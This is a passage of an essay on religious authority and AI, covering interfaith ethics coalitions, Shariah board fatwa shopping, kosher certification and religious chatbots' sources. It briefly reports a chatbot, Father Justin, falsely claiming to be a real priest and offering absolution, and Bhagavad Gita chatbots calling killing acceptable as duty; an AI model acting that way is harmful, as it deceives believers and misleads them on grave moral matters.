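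The signatures do not support this representative claim. It would hold only if each leader could represent everyone who shares his or her religion, which no Hindu or Buddhist leader can do. Most of the people counted have probably never heard of the Rome Call, so they have had no chance to accept or reject the claim. The 85 percent figure is also too high. Pew has since estimated that about 76 percent of people had a religious affiliation in 2020.

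The four organisers also presented a Hiroshima Appeal, which urged an immediate end to "all armed conflicts". Because the appeal covered every war, a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and a forum in Abu Dhabi could issue it together during the war in Gaza without having to agree about any particular war.

The coalition has kept growing, including by adding three American technology companies. Cisco signed in 2024 (Vatican, *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2024), and Qualcomm and Salesforce followed in 2025. The Rome Call's *Civil society* page lists smaller supporters, including a Catholic girls' school in Dallas and the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya, which represents Ayatollah Sistani in North America. In November 2026 the academy and the Abu Dhabi forum signed an agreement to cooperate more closely.

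Other religious bodies have begun to reuse the principles. Religions for Peace's *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026) credits the academy with developing them, but introduces them by referring to the eleven religions that met in Hiroshima. A reader could easily conclude that those religions had developed them together.

### What a company promises when it signs

The 2020 text of the Rome Call commits a company to very little. Its sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote the six principles. The initiative's web page *The call* describes a stronger promise, that signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. According to its *Join Us* page, organisations that want to join must also make concrete commitments, promote the principles to others and report what they have done. None of these texts provides for an auditor, a deadline or a penalty.

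The principles are stricter on the website than in the document. In 2020 the signatories agreed that "in principle, AI systems must be explainable". On the website, they must be "understandable to all". No large language model meets that standard, since even the engineers who build one can explain only part of how it reaches an answer. A company accused of breaking this principle could point to the words "in principle" in the text it signed.

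The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) reports that the academy's new president, Renzo Pegoraro, called for "translating ethics into practice" when Salesforce joined. To show that it had done so, a signatory would need to name something it changed because of the Rome Call. IBM writes that it reaffirmed its commitment in Hiroshima, which shows continued support but doesn't show that it changed any product.

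### The Faith-AI Covenant

The Faith-AI Covenant began with meetings and is meant to produce a text later. Its New York roundtable on 30 April 2026 brought OpenAI and Anthropic together with religious organisations. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who later became a British minister, told the Associated Press (in a report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer) that she hoped for an eventual "set of norms or principles" that companies would abide by. Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, a participant, warned that religious communities "see priorities differently".

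IBTimes UK names 13 religious organisations among the participants, several of them diaspora bodies, though it does not name every guest. Six describe themselves as Christian: the Catholic Archdiocese of Newark, the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the World Council of Churches, the United Church of Christ and Vanguard University. The only Muslim organisation named is a mosque, Masjid Muhammad, though there are two billion Muslims in the world. One of the two Buddhist groups belongs to Won Buddhism, a movement that began in Korea in the early twentieth century.

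The convener is the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, based in Geneva. The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice* dates its founding to 2018. It grew out of a forum on protecting children online, held in Abu Dhabi that year, which the UAE's interior ministry helped organise. It has since worked on extremism and human trafficking. Press accounts of the New York meeting do not identify the alliance's funders. Its origins and the choice of Abu Dhabi for the final summit make Emirati support plausible but do not prove it, so a company should ask who funds the alliance before accepting an invitation.

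The alliance's technology partner is Precognition, a London firm that Shields runs. It advises governments and companies on AI, so its clients could include companies that the covenant is supposed to restrain. Nothing suggests that the firm has misused its position, but the organisers could easily publish a list of its clients in the AI industry.

The organisers planned further roundtables in Beijing, Bengaluru, Nairobi, Paris and Singapore, and later replaced Beijing with Shanghai and added Rome. The Nairobi meeting on 13 October 2026 was the third in the series, according to Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026), so only one other roundtable had taken place since New York. The All Africa Conference of Churches and the Evangelical Alliance of Kenya sent representatives, and Muslim leaders took part.

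The choice of convener can determine what a coalition talks about before anyone proposes a clause. Much of the Nairobi discussion concerned children and radicalisation, the alliance's long-standing subjects, though it also covered African languages and values. A different convener might have started with Kenyan annotators, some of whom earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI.

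In October the initiative was still working out its principles, so companies had no agreed covenant to sign. The organisers expect to bring the results together in Abu Dhabi, where a steering group will take over drafting the covenant and work out how to monitor it. The covenant will be voluntary. Because the New York roundtable met under the Chatham House Rule, outsiders may never learn who asked for or opposed a clause in the final text.

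### Blended traditions and missing atheists

Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who studies Catholic social thought and sits on Meta's Oversight Board, worries about companies gathering wisdom from many traditions. He told Fauria that a tradition's defining features could disappear into a mix that favours the middle ground or Western religions. He thinks living traditions learn from one another organically, whereas AI often "just throws it all together".

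Carozza's objection was about AI models, and it applies less to a coalition. The Buddhists who signed the Rome Call remained Buddhists, and their temples still teach that attachment causes suffering. But a developer that trained a model on the six principles as a summary of religious ethics would do what Carozza fears. The model would learn nothing from them about karma, the sabbath or what to tell a widow, because a list that representatives of eleven religions can all sign leaves out whatever makes those religions different.

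People with no religion have a separate complaint, which is that an interfaith coalition by definition has no delegate for them. They make up about a quarter of the world's population. The Global Ethic invited everyone, "whether religious or not", to adopt its commitments, but others had already written the text. Secular groups such as the Center for Humane Technology attended the New York roundtable as technology specialists, not on behalf of atheists. Rumman Chowdhury, who called such meetings a distraction at best, also doubts that religion is the best place to look for answers about AI and ethics.

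An interfaith body is entitled to consist of religious people, just as a bishops' conference consists of bishops, but a company is unfair to non-religious people if it treats that body's text as the moral view of humanity. In RSIS's *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, Paul Hedges, a scholar of interreligious relations, argues that religious people and atheists must both take part in the conversation. A company could easily find non-religious people to consult. For example, Humanists International, a federation of non-religious organisations, adopted its own declaration on AI in 2025.

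### Using a thin text against a company

The best defence of a thin common text is that outsiders can use it to put pressure on companies. A company can dismiss one church's demand as sectarian, but that is harder when Catholics, Muslims and Sikhs make the same demand in the same words. Once a company has signed, shareholders, journalists and its own employees can quote its promise back to it. Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals in the United States, values another multifaith statement on AI for providing "a shared moral vocabulary", according to the association's *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*. Three of that statement's five principles, transparency, privacy and security, are also in the Rome Call.

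It is easier to hold a company to a specific promise. In June 2020, a few months after signing the Rome Call, IBM told the US Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. In 2023, journalists discovered that it had taken a British government contract for a biometrics system that would include face matching. They quoted the 2020 promise, and IBM had to explain why it thought the contract was consistent with it. The Rome Call mentions facial recognition only as a technology that needs new regulation, so it would have given the journalists much weaker grounds for challenging the contract.

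A coalition could keep its broad principles and add a few checkable promises, such as publishing how many people from each tradition a company consulted. The calculation for seven delegates suggests that few such clauses would survive if every delegate had a veto. One solution is to allow reservations, as treaties often do, so that a member can sign while formally excluding a provision it cannot accept. A clause that five of seven religious bodies accepted could then stay in the text, with the two refusals and their reasons printed beside it. A developer would learn more from those refusals than from another unanimous statement about human dignity.

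## Paying religious experts to certify: Shariah boards and fatwa shopping

A company that wants more than signatures on a list of principles can pay religious experts to examine and certify its product. Islamic banks have done this since the 1970s. Islamic law forbids interest, gambling and contracts with too much uncertainty, and few customers can tell whether a home-finance contract avoids all three. An AI company that sought religious certification would be buying a similar service.

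### How a bank gets a product approved

Suppose a bank in Dubai wants to finance cars without charging interest. Its staff draft a contract in which the bank buys a car for $20,000 and sells it to a customer for $23,000, payable over three years. Most jurists allow this profit because it comes from a sale, but only if the bank really owns the car for a time and bears the risk of losing it.

The bank sends the draft to its Shariah board, typically three or four jurists. They may ask for changes, such as a later date for the transfer of ownership, and when they are satisfied they sign a fatwa. The bank's Shariah staff then check a sample of the contracts to see whether employees bought each car before selling it. Once a year the board reports to shareholders on whether the bank has complied.

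Shareholders often formally appoint a bank's Shariah board, but managers usually propose the names, and the bank pays the fees. *Setting 'Other' Standards* (Bassens, Derudder and Witlox, 2011) describes the scholars as paid both to assess the bank's products and to reassure its customers. The bank needs a careful scholar to assess products and a well-known one to reassure customers.

### What the choice of scholar does to the result

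When Sunni jurists disagree, none of them has the power to overrule the rest, so a bank refused by one can ask another. Critics call this fatwa shopping. *Shariah Framework Based on Qualities of Shariah Scholars Towards Islamic Fatwa Shopping* (Yakasai and Muhammad, 2023) describes it as collecting opinions from several scholars until one suits the bank's managers. The paper's survey of 250 scholars and students in Nigeria covered the qualities a mufti should have, so it does not show how often banks do this.

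The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a product is doubtful, and each scholar would approve it with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If the bank may ask five scholars, the chance that at least one approves is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83.

The customer sees only the approval. Suppose also that each scholar would approve a sound product with probability 0.95. If the bank can ask only one scholar, a sound product is about three times as likely to be certified as a doubtful one. If it can ask five, a sound product is almost certain to be certified but only 1.2 times as likely as a doubtful one, so the customer learns very little from the certificate.

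Requiring three signatures helps only if someone other than the bank chooses the scholars. Three scholars picked at random would all approve the doubtful product less than 3 percent of the time. But if the bank can consult ten scholars first and appoint three who approve of the product, its chance of getting a unanimous board is about 62 percent.

Many real scholars trained in the same schools and read the same standards, so their opinions are not independent, which makes fatwa shopping harder. But a bank can read scholars' earlier fatwas and go first to the one most likely to agree, rather than asking at random. If that scholar agrees, there is no refusal for a critic to find.

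Gavin and Wilkinson, in *Scholars in demand*, report that boards have the right to veto products but rarely if ever use it. This may be because scholars and bankers settle problems while the contract is still a draft. Mehmet Asutay, who taught Islamic finance at Durham University, gave them an explanation less flattering to the banks, saying that they prefer "pragmatists", who treat Islamic law as a set of technical rules, over scholars who would also ask what an investment does to society or the environment. Outsiders could test these explanations against the drafts that scholars sent back, but banks seldom publish them.

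A bank can have good reasons to ask a second scholar. The first may not understand the product, and a Muslim who doubts a mufti's answer about her own fasting is allowed to ask another. But she knows both answers and takes responsibility for choosing between them, whereas the bank's customers never hear about the first scholar's refusal. A bank could answer this objection by publishing the refusal next to the approval.

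### Twenty scholars and half the seats

Customers limit how far a bank can shop for scholars. Humayon Dar, whose firm advised banks on choosing scholars, told Gavin and Wilkinson that a product for the Gulf would probably fail if its Shariah board had three scholars from the Far East, because Muslims tend to trust the scholars they know. He estimated that about 260 scholars worldwide were qualified in finance. Western banks concentrated on the 20 most popular, and one of them, Nizam Yaquby of Bahrain, sat on 35 to 40 boards.

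Customers can find it hard to check whether even a famous scholar is trustworthy. Gavin and Wilkinson describe a young Muslim who asked on an internet forum whether he could trust the fatwas of certain scholars, including the Syrian Abdul Sattar Abu Ghuddah. The reply about Abu Ghuddah was a recommendation from the Islamic Bank of Britain, where he sat on the board.

Virk, Nawaz and Molyneux (2022), in *A canary in a Coalmine!*, measured this concentration at 47 Islamic banks in the Gulf between 2007 and 2017. Twenty prominent scholars held about half of the board seats, and their share ranged from 33 to 72 percent depending on the year. A customer who sees similar products certified by five banks may therefore be counting the opinion of the same three men five times.

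Virk and colleagues expected banks with more of these scholars to perform worse, because entrenched insiders often harm a company. They compared each bank's share of prominent scholars with its return on assets. For the 30 publicly traded banks, they also compared it with Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets. They controlled for country, year, bank size, debt and the make-up of the ordinary board of directors.

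Contrary to the researchers' expectations, banks with a larger share of prominent scholars on their boards did better on both measures. A board made up entirely of such scholars was associated with a return on assets about 0.55 percentage points higher than a board with none, a large difference given that the average return was 0.42%.

The paper's abstract also reports that performance suffers when a prominent scholar chairs the board, but the evidence for this is weak. The drop in return on assets was close to zero. The drop in Tobin's Q was significant only at the 10 percent level, a result that chance alone would produce one time in ten. The same calculations also linked a prominent chair to a separate gain in performance, which nearly cancels out the drop at the average level of concentration.

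*The impact of proximity within elite corporate networks* (2023), which covers 140 Islamic financial institutions in 16 countries, found that closer links between boards were associated with better performance up to a point and worse performance beyond it.

None of these figures measures whether the scholars judged correctly. If one bank's board rejects three profitable products because they conceal interest and another bank's board approves them, the second bank will probably earn more. A bank could also earn more because customers trust its strict scholars, or it could have famous scholars because it was already rich enough to afford them. Virk and colleagues also argue that a Shariah board is supposed to restrict what a bank may invest in, so profit is a doubtful way to judge it. They want regulators to make banks disclose what they pay scholars, how many products their boards assessed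 and approved, and the minutes of board meetings.

### Taqi Usmani and the Islamic bonds

In November 2007 Muhammad Taqi Usmani, one of the most respected of these scholars, said publicly that many of the *sukuk* (often called Islamic bonds) his colleagues had certified broke Islamic law. Usmani, a former judge of Pakistan's Supreme Court, chaired the Shariah board of the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), a body in Bahrain that writes the industry's standards.

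The buyer of a sukuk is supposed to own a share of an asset, such as a building or a business, and to share in its profits and losses. But many issuers had promised to buy the asset back at its original price, whatever it was then worth. An investor with that promise gets regular payments and then all the money back, much like the holder of an ordinary bond that pays interest. Usmani objected that such sukuk abandon the sharing of profit and loss.

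The market shrank soon afterwards. *Setting Shari'a standards* (Bassens, Derudder and Witlox 2011), the published version of their paper, reports that companies and governments issued $18.3 billion of sukuk in the first half of 2007 and 40 percent less in the first half of 2008. In all of 2008, the total fell from $47 billion to about $20 billion.

Usmani's criticism probably contributed to the first drop in issuance, but nobody can say how much. Credit markets had been in trouble since the summer of 2007, and Bassens and colleagues attribute much of the later fall to the global crisis. Their figures imply that issuance in the second half of 2008 was down by roughly two-thirds on a year earlier, a steeper fall than in the months just after he spoke.

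The episode is good evidence that a scholar can still correct the industry from inside it, since Usmani sat on about a dozen boards himself and had something to lose. But such a correction can come late. By the time Usmani objected, Shariah boards had approved these sukuk and investors had bought billions of dollars' worth.

### Standards, seat limits and a central council

AAOIFI followed up in February 2008 with a statement restricting promises to buy back assets at face value. A clear written standard makes shopping harder because fewer scholars will sign off on a product that plainly breaks it. If a standard lowered each scholar's chance of approving a doubtful product from 0.3 to 0.05, a bank that asked five scholars would get at least one approval about 23 percent of the time instead of 83 percent. But AAOIFI's standards bind banks only where a regulator adopts them, as Bahrain's has,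 and the scholars who write them also sit on banks' Shariah boards.

This second weakness showed when AAOIFI began drafting limits on how many boards one scholar could join. Reuters reported that two members of AAOIFI's own Shariah board, Yaquby and Mohamed Al Qari, spoke against the limits at a conference in Bahrain. Yaquby asked why scholars should face a limit when lawyers and accounting firms work for several banks. Al Qari said that a degree in Islamic law does not qualify anyone to supervise a bank, and that junior scholars need to learn from senior ones. Bankers doubted that scholars would vote to cut their own income.

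Yaquby's comparison partly works against him, because lawyers and auditors may serve many clients but are bound by conflict-of-interest rules that outside bodies can enforce. Al Qari's argument is stronger. A sudden limit of one seat each would have put untrained people on boards, and an untrained scholar may be easier for a bank to persuade. But apprentices need board seats as well as teachers, and introducing the limit over several years would free some seats for them. Malaysia's central bank limited each scholar to one board, which Gavin and Wilkinson say vastly increased the number of scholars serving.

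Malaysia also went further than limiting seats. Under a 2009 law, rulings by the central bank's Shariah Advisory Council bind Islamic banks and the courts, and they prevail over rulings by a bank's own Shariah board. A bank that dislikes a council ruling therefore gains nothing by asking another scholar in Malaysia.

The drawback of a single council is that its opinion becomes final on questions about which jurists disagree. The Malaysian authorities long allowed financing in which a customer sells an item to the bank and immediately buys it back at a higher price on credit. Most Gulf jurists regard this as a loan with interest. A Malaysian Muslim who agreed with them could avoid the product, but she could not get a court to apply their view. In 2019 Malaysia's highest court upheld the council's power to bind the courts by only five votes to four.

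A central council does not remove the conflict of interest either. The government wants Islamic finance to grow. A separate council for the capital markets "supports market growth" while upholding the integrity of Islamic law, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Announces New Shariah Advisory Council*. These aims conflict whenever a profitable product is doubtful under Islamic law. International companies can also choose between countries, much as a bank elsewhere chooses between scholars.

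### Why kosher certifiers compete to be strict

American food companies also choose and pay their own religious certifiers, and the results seem to be much better. More than three hundred private certifiers inspect kosher food, which follows Jewish dietary law, according to *Kosher* (Lytton, 2013), a law professor's history of the system. In the early 1900s the trade was notorious for price-fixing, racketeering and murder. The Forward's *Scandal and Self-Correction in Kosher Food* cites an estimate that 40 to 65 percent of the meat sold as kosher in New York City then was not kosher.

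Customers often did not know which rabbi, if any, had supervised their food. Jewish Review of Books' *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System* credits the improvement in kosher certification to agencies that put their own symbols on packages, such as the OU of the Orthodox Union. An agency with a symbol had a reputation to lose, so it trained and supervised its inspectors.

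The agencies also have unusually attentive customers. *Could Kosher Certification Improve Food Safety and Nutritional Labeling?* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) reports from a talk by Lytton that only about 8 percent of people who buy kosher food are religiously observant and eat nothing else, but that this group often finds mistakes and warns others. A shopper can notice, for example, that a biscuit labelled dairy-free lists milk powder as an ingredient. Certifiers also check one another, because an agency that certifies the biscuit relies on other agencies' approval of the flavouring and the fat, and suffers if they are careless (Food Safety News, 2013).

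These pressures showed in 2013, when Doheny, a Los Angeles butcher, was caught bringing in meat that its certifier had not supervised. A rival agency quickly took over some of the certifier's clients, according to The Forward, and the certifier called in auditors from the Orthodox Union to rescue its reputation.

Competition does not always work this way. The Regulatory Review notes that certifiers sometimes lower their standards to win clients, as a congressional panel accused credit rating agencies of doing before the financial crisis. Islamic finance resembles credit rating in that hardly anyone reads the two hundred pages behind a sukuk, whereas a customer can easily read a biscuit packet. Scholars also mostly sell their services as individuals, and one bank's board seldom relies on another's work as a biscuit's certifier relies on whoever certified the flavouring.

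Competition among kosher certifiers has its own bias, towards strictness. Lenient customers accept a strict agency's symbol, but strict customers reject a lenient one's, so a manufacturer that wants to sell to everybody hires the strict agency. Conservative rabbis, for instance, accept some cheeses and wines that the main Orthodox agencies do not. The symbol on a supermarket packet therefore reflects the requirements of a small observant minority, which makes it useful to them but a poor guide to what most Jews think their law demands.

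### A seal for an AI model

No religious authority is publicly known to have certified a general-purpose AI model. The closest case is NurAI, a chatbot that the Malaysian company Zetrix AI launched in August 2025 as a "Shariah-aligned" language model. Zetrix AI's *Malaysia Builds the World's First Shariah-Aligned AI* refers to a formal Shariah Supervisory Board but does not name its members. It also says the company is working with religious bodies, including Malaysia's Department of Islamic Development (JAKIM) and al-Azhar, to help shape frameworks "in the future".

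Zetrix AI (2025) announced in a press release that it had signed a letter of intent with the Malaysian government on 13 September 2025 to develop certification standards for AI, with JAKIM guiding the certification of NurAI. The letter did not itself certify the model. But Barakah Insider's *Malaysia's Zetrix AI Unveils "NurAI", the World's First Shariah-Aligned LLM* describes the model as developed with these bodies "to ensure rigorous compliance", so a reader could easily believe that al-Azhar had approved it.

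The letter also proposes an official JAKIM channel on NurAI for legal rulings and halal certification. JAKIM has long experience of certifying food, but with NurAI it would be judging a product that carries JAKIM's own material, so a different body should decide whether to certify it.

A Shariah board has certified other kinds of software. Salaam Gateway's *Blade Labs' ZeroH platform receives Shariah certification* reports that the board of Amanie, an advisory firm, issued a fatwa approving a system that automates Islamic financial contracts. The fatwa confirms that the software carries out steps in the right order, such as a purchase before a sale. Scholars can check a fixed sequence once and expect it to stay the same, but a chatbot may give different answers to the same question, and its developer may replace the underlying model.

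Jewish chatbots have mostly certified themselves. In April 2023 the rabbinical court of the Skver Hasidim, a strictly Orthodox group based in New York State, banned all use of AI. Within days, according to *Hasidic approaches to AI* (Cooper, 2025), a member of Chabad, another Hasidic movement, had built a filtered version of ChatGPT called Kosher.Chat. It stated that it would not give authoritative answers on Jewish law, but it gave answers when people asked. Kosher AI, KosherGPT and RavGPT followed. Cooper finds it unclear whether rabbis oversee them or what standard makes them kosher, the same problem that buyers of New York meat had a century ago.

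The Skver ban also suggests why the kosher model may not transfer well to AI. Kosher agencies depend on their strictest customers to catch mistakes, and some of the strictest believers will not use a chatbot at all. Those who do use one can see its answers and publish the bad ones, which gives them an advantage over buyers of sukuk. But a user often asks a religious question because she does not know the answer, so she may not recognise a wrong one.

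A useful seal would need much more detail than "Shariah-compliant". *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) reports that Malaysian scholars want an AI system either to name the school of law it follows or to give answers from several sources. NurAI's planned features include advice on medical ethics, according to TechNode Global. A family asking about a brain-dead relative would need to know whether that advice follows the jurists who met in Amman or those who met in Mecca, which they could not learn from the label "Shariah-aligned". The seal should also list the scholars, the version of the model and the questions they tested, and it should lapse when the developer changes the model.

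One way to avoid fatwa shopping is to ask a body that does not depend on AI companies for fees. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told the International Islamic Fiqh Academy that his government wanted its fatwas and advice on new technologies, including AI, according to Astro Awani's *Penerapan AI perlu berlandas aspek kemanusiaan, nilai dan etika* (2026). The academy, which issued the Amman ruling on brain death, can set out general principles, but its jurists meet for a few days at a time and could hardly inspect each new version of a chatbot.

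A company that hires its own certifiers can still make their approval credible. Before it knows their decision, it can announce which scholars it has asked, agree to pay them the same fee whatever they decide, and promise to publish the decision. If they refuse to certify and the company goes to a second panel, users would then see both decisions.

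## How the internet and chatbots change who is heard

A company that hires certifiers knows whom it has consulted, but its model also learns about a tradition from text the company has collected, and much of that text comes from the people who published the most on the web. Those writers become spokespeople for the tradition, mostly without knowing it, before the company has invited anyone.

### From the mosque to the search engine

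In 1990, a Muslim student in Leicester would probably have asked the imam of a nearby mosque whether she could take out a loan with interest. By 2005, a student like her could type the question into a search engine. One likely answer came from IslamQA.info, a Salafi website that Muhammad al-Munajjid started in Saudi Arabia in the late 1990s. The site publishes in more than a dozen languages, and a 2015 ranking of web traffic placed it first among sites about Islam. Most Leicester mosques follow the Hanafi school, so her imam would have answered many questions differently from the site.

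The web gave an advantage to organisations that write a lot and can pay translators. A village imam may answer twenty questions a day, but he answers them aloud, so search engines cannot find his answers and models cannot be trained on them. Chabad, the Hasidic movement, was answering questions online by the late 1980s, and its main site now has more than 102,000 pages. Jehovah's Witnesses, who have about nine million active members, publish in more than 1,000 languages.

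Heidi Campbell, who studies religion and digital media, warned against concluding that the internet simply undermines religious authority. In a 2007 article based on interviews with Jews, Christians and Muslims, she separated four things that people may mean by authority: leaders' roles, institutions, shared beliefs and sacred texts. Her 2010 study of 100 religious blogs found that bloggers affirmed traditional authority more often than they challenged it. IslamQA fits her account because it weakens the local imam's role but supports its answers with the Quran and reports about the Prophet, which may increase a reader's trust in those texts.

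### What the training text contains

Google and others have trained models on C4, a collection of text from about 15 million websites. Of its 20 largest religious sites, 14 are Christian, one is Muslim, and none is Hindu or Buddhist. The largest Christian site belongs to a single evangelical congregation in Los Angeles.

The imbalance can be greater in small languages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) collected web text in 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70 percent of these, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. One reason is that language-recognition software is often trained on a Bible translation, the only clean text available. Many of these collections are tiny, some with fewer than 20 documents, and the figure does not separate the Bible from Wikipedia. But a model's main sample of some peoples' languages may be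 a Bible that missionaries translated.

*Modeling the Sacred* (2024) describes another large web collection, in which researchers found significant amounts of Jehovah's Witness text in 37 languages and Latter-day Saint text in two. They reported no significant amount of Quranic text.

Some developers have asked religious experts about such data. For *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023), researchers trained speech models on readings of the New Testament. They consulted Christian ethicists and concluded that most Christians would not consider the text too sacred for this use. They also checked the models' output and found little religious bias. Non-Christian speakers of those languages might have raised a different issue, such as whether they wanted one religion's scripture to represent their language.

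Models do not necessarily favour a religious group that wrote a large share of their training text. Jehovah's Witnesses are among the most prolific religious publishers, yet the models in the study of religious conversion favoured leaving the religion. A group's critics also publish, and developers train models further after the models have learned from the web.

### Which sources appear in the answers

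The most detailed count for one movement is of Chabad. *Study Finds Chabad Most Cited Jewish Source in AI*, an article on the Chabad news site Anash.org, reports that a family foundation asked Claude Opus 4.7 each of 30 common questions about Jewish life twice. Researchers judged which Jewish movement's perspective each answer reflected, and found Chabad's in 22 of the 30. They gave a movement 60 points for being the main influence on an answer, 30 for the second and 10 for the third. Chabad received 31.7 percent of the points, which is more than half of the 60 percent maximum if a movement can take only one place per answer. Orthodox Jews, including Chabad, make up about 9 percent of Jewish adults in the United States.

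The study probably overstates Chabad's influence. The foundation's head openly admires the movement, and one question was about the *Tanya*, Chabad's own founding text. The researchers also identified Chabad's influence by wording and customs rather than links, which is unreliable when most observant Jews share a practice. SEOmonitor's *AI Visibility Report for chabad.org in ChatGPT and AI Overviews* (2026) counts citations and lists chabad.org among the sources of 53 percent of ChatGPT's answers in Britain, but it covers only searches for which the site already competes. Together, the two measurements make it likely that Chabad has an outsized influence, but they don't show how large it is.

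For *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026), Akbar, Hussain and colleagues collected answers from six AI systems in Australia and Britain. They found that the systems repeatedly drew on a small group of websites, including IslamQA.info, SeekersGuidance, the Yaqeen Institute and Egypt's Dar al-Ifta. They give no count for each site and drew their conclusions from only half of their question sets. In one example, two phones gave similar answers to the same question about faith, but one cited mostly recognised Islamic sites, while the other's sources included social media and discussion forums.

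Websites may also explain why some models do better on one school of law than another. Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did best on Hanafi rulings because it was trained on IslamQA.org, a separate site from al-Munajjid's despite the similar name.

The web cannot be the whole explanation, though. Leading models learn from many of the same pages, yet Abdelaal and colleagues found that they favour different Sunni schools. The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, an evangelical publisher's comparison of seven models, also found differences. Two models guided readers towards Christian faith, three guided them away and two treated religions roughly equally. The publisher guesses that developers' decisions about how to weight sources caused the differences, which fits the evidence. If it is right, developers can do something about the imbalance. Before inviting anyone to speak for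 a tradition, a developer could ask its model a hundred common questions about that tradition and count the sites it cites, to see which sources it already relies on.

### Who answers for a religious chatbot?

The developers of a religious chatbot can choose the texts it searches, so a user needs to know who they are and who will correct a wrong answer. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, a lay-run organisation in California that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot in the form of a priest called Father Justin. It told users it was a real priest living in Assisi, offered one of them absolution, and said a baby could be baptised with Gatorade in an emergency. Catholic teaching reserves absolution for priests and requires water for baptism. Critics knew whom to complain to, which is partly why Catholic Answers took only days after the first complaints to turn the character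 into a lay theologian named Justin.

Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions using a library of more than 20,000 Catholic documents and links to them. Popes and councils wrote many of the documents, but Longbeard decides which to include, and no bishop approves the answers. A user can catch a bad summary by following the links but is unlikely to notice that a document is missing from the library.

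Many chatbots based on the Bhagavad Gita have no religious institution behind them. In this Hindu scripture, the god Krishna advises a warrior before a battle. Independent programmers released several such chatbots in early 2023, and some answered in Krishna's voice. Simulated sacred authority of this kind troubled some of the Hindus whom Das and colleagues interviewed. The journalist Nadia Nooreyezdan reported in Rest of World that three of the chatbots produced answers that called killing acceptable if it was a person's duty. The programmers had used an authentic text, in which Krishna does tell the warrior to fight, but no teacher was there to ask users why they wanted to know.

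The developers of Ansari, the Islamic assistant, are more open about their choices. Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) report in *Ansari* that it has handled more than 140,000 conversations since June 2023. Its published instructions place it in the Sunni tradition and tell it to cite the Quran, reports about the Prophet and legal rulings only from its search results. They also tell it not to present minority opinions as mainstream, so someone has to decide which opinions are in the minority, and the women scholars of Cirebon might disagree with the result. Users can report mistakes, and the developers' review of 1,914 comments found 28 serious cases, but no jurist is responsible for the answers.

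Ansari looks up legal rulings in an encyclopedia of about 18,000 pages produced by Kuwait's religious affairs ministry. Atif and colleagues took their answer key from the same work. If the encyclopedia leaves out a position, a chatbot that relies on it may never mention that position, and a test based on the same encyclopedia will not detect the omission.

In November 2026 Muhammadiyah, one of Indonesia's two largest Muslim organisations, launched its own chatbot. According to Berita Harian's *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah* (2026), it answers questions about worship, daily life and fatwas, but users must not treat its answers as official fatwas. So even an organisation with its own council of jurists does not let a chatbot issue rulings in its name. Muhammadiyah's members at least know who is responsible for the chatbot, and their delegates elect the organisation's leaders. Other Indonesians need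 to know whose chatbot it is, because Muhammadiyah has often begun Ramadan on a different day from the government.

### Warnings and rules for clergy

Most official responses have been warnings to believers. In November 2026 Turkey's Diyanet brought fatwa boards from several countries to Istanbul, and their closing declaration said people should not regard AI applications as an authority for fatwas (Haberler, *Diyanet'in fetva toplantısı sonuç bildirgesinde yapay zeka uyarısı yer aldı*, 2026). Ata's *Seeking a fatwa?* reports that in July the UAE's fatwa council had told Muslims to take rulings only from authorised national institutions and licensed scholars. The council was worried about social media and anonymous accounts, but its advice would also exclude chatbots.

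An adviser to Egypt's Grand Mufti was milder. According to Veto, he told a television programme that ChatGPT is a useful research aid but that specialists have not fully reviewed the material behind it. Some of that material probably comes from his own institution, Dar al-Ifta, which Akbar and colleagues list among the sources.

These warnings may not change much. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026), a study of 695 Americans, found that religious people were receptive to moral guidance from AI, contrary to the common assumption. An outright ban, like the one the Skver Hasidim imposed in 2023, needs a close community to enforce it.

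Religious leaders have more control over their own clergy. In February 2026 Pope Leo XIV told the priests of Rome, his own diocese, to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI, which he said could never share faith. Kadous and colleagues found that imams and teachers were among the heaviest users of the Islamic chatbot Ansari for drafting sermons and lessons. The chatbot's choice of sources can therefore affect what worshippers hear, even if they have never used a chatbot.

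### More voices for each person, fewer for everyone

Chatbots can let people bypass religious gatekeepers. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they lower linguistic, financial and institutional barriers. Das and colleagues interviewed a woman who had never studied Hindu scripture in depth and used AI to find verses that might help with stress at the office. In eJewishPhilanthropy's *TEXTUAL ANALYSIS*, Rabbi Zohar Atkins makes a similar case for Torah study. Max Hollander worries that people who get instant answers will stop toiling over the texts, an effort Jews value for its own sake.

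The opposing argument is that a few remote publishers are replacing thousands of local teachers. Both arguments can be true at once. Imagine 1,000 towns, each with one imam, who all answer the same number of questions. If someone picks two questions at random, the chance that the same imam answered both is 0.1 percent. If half of all questions then go to a chatbot that draws equally on five websites, each website supplies 10 percent of the answers and each imam 0.05 percent. The chance that two answers come from the same authority is now

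1,000 × 0.0005² + 5 × 0.1² ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percent, which is fifty times higher. Yet each believer, who used to hear one imam, can now hear six authorities.

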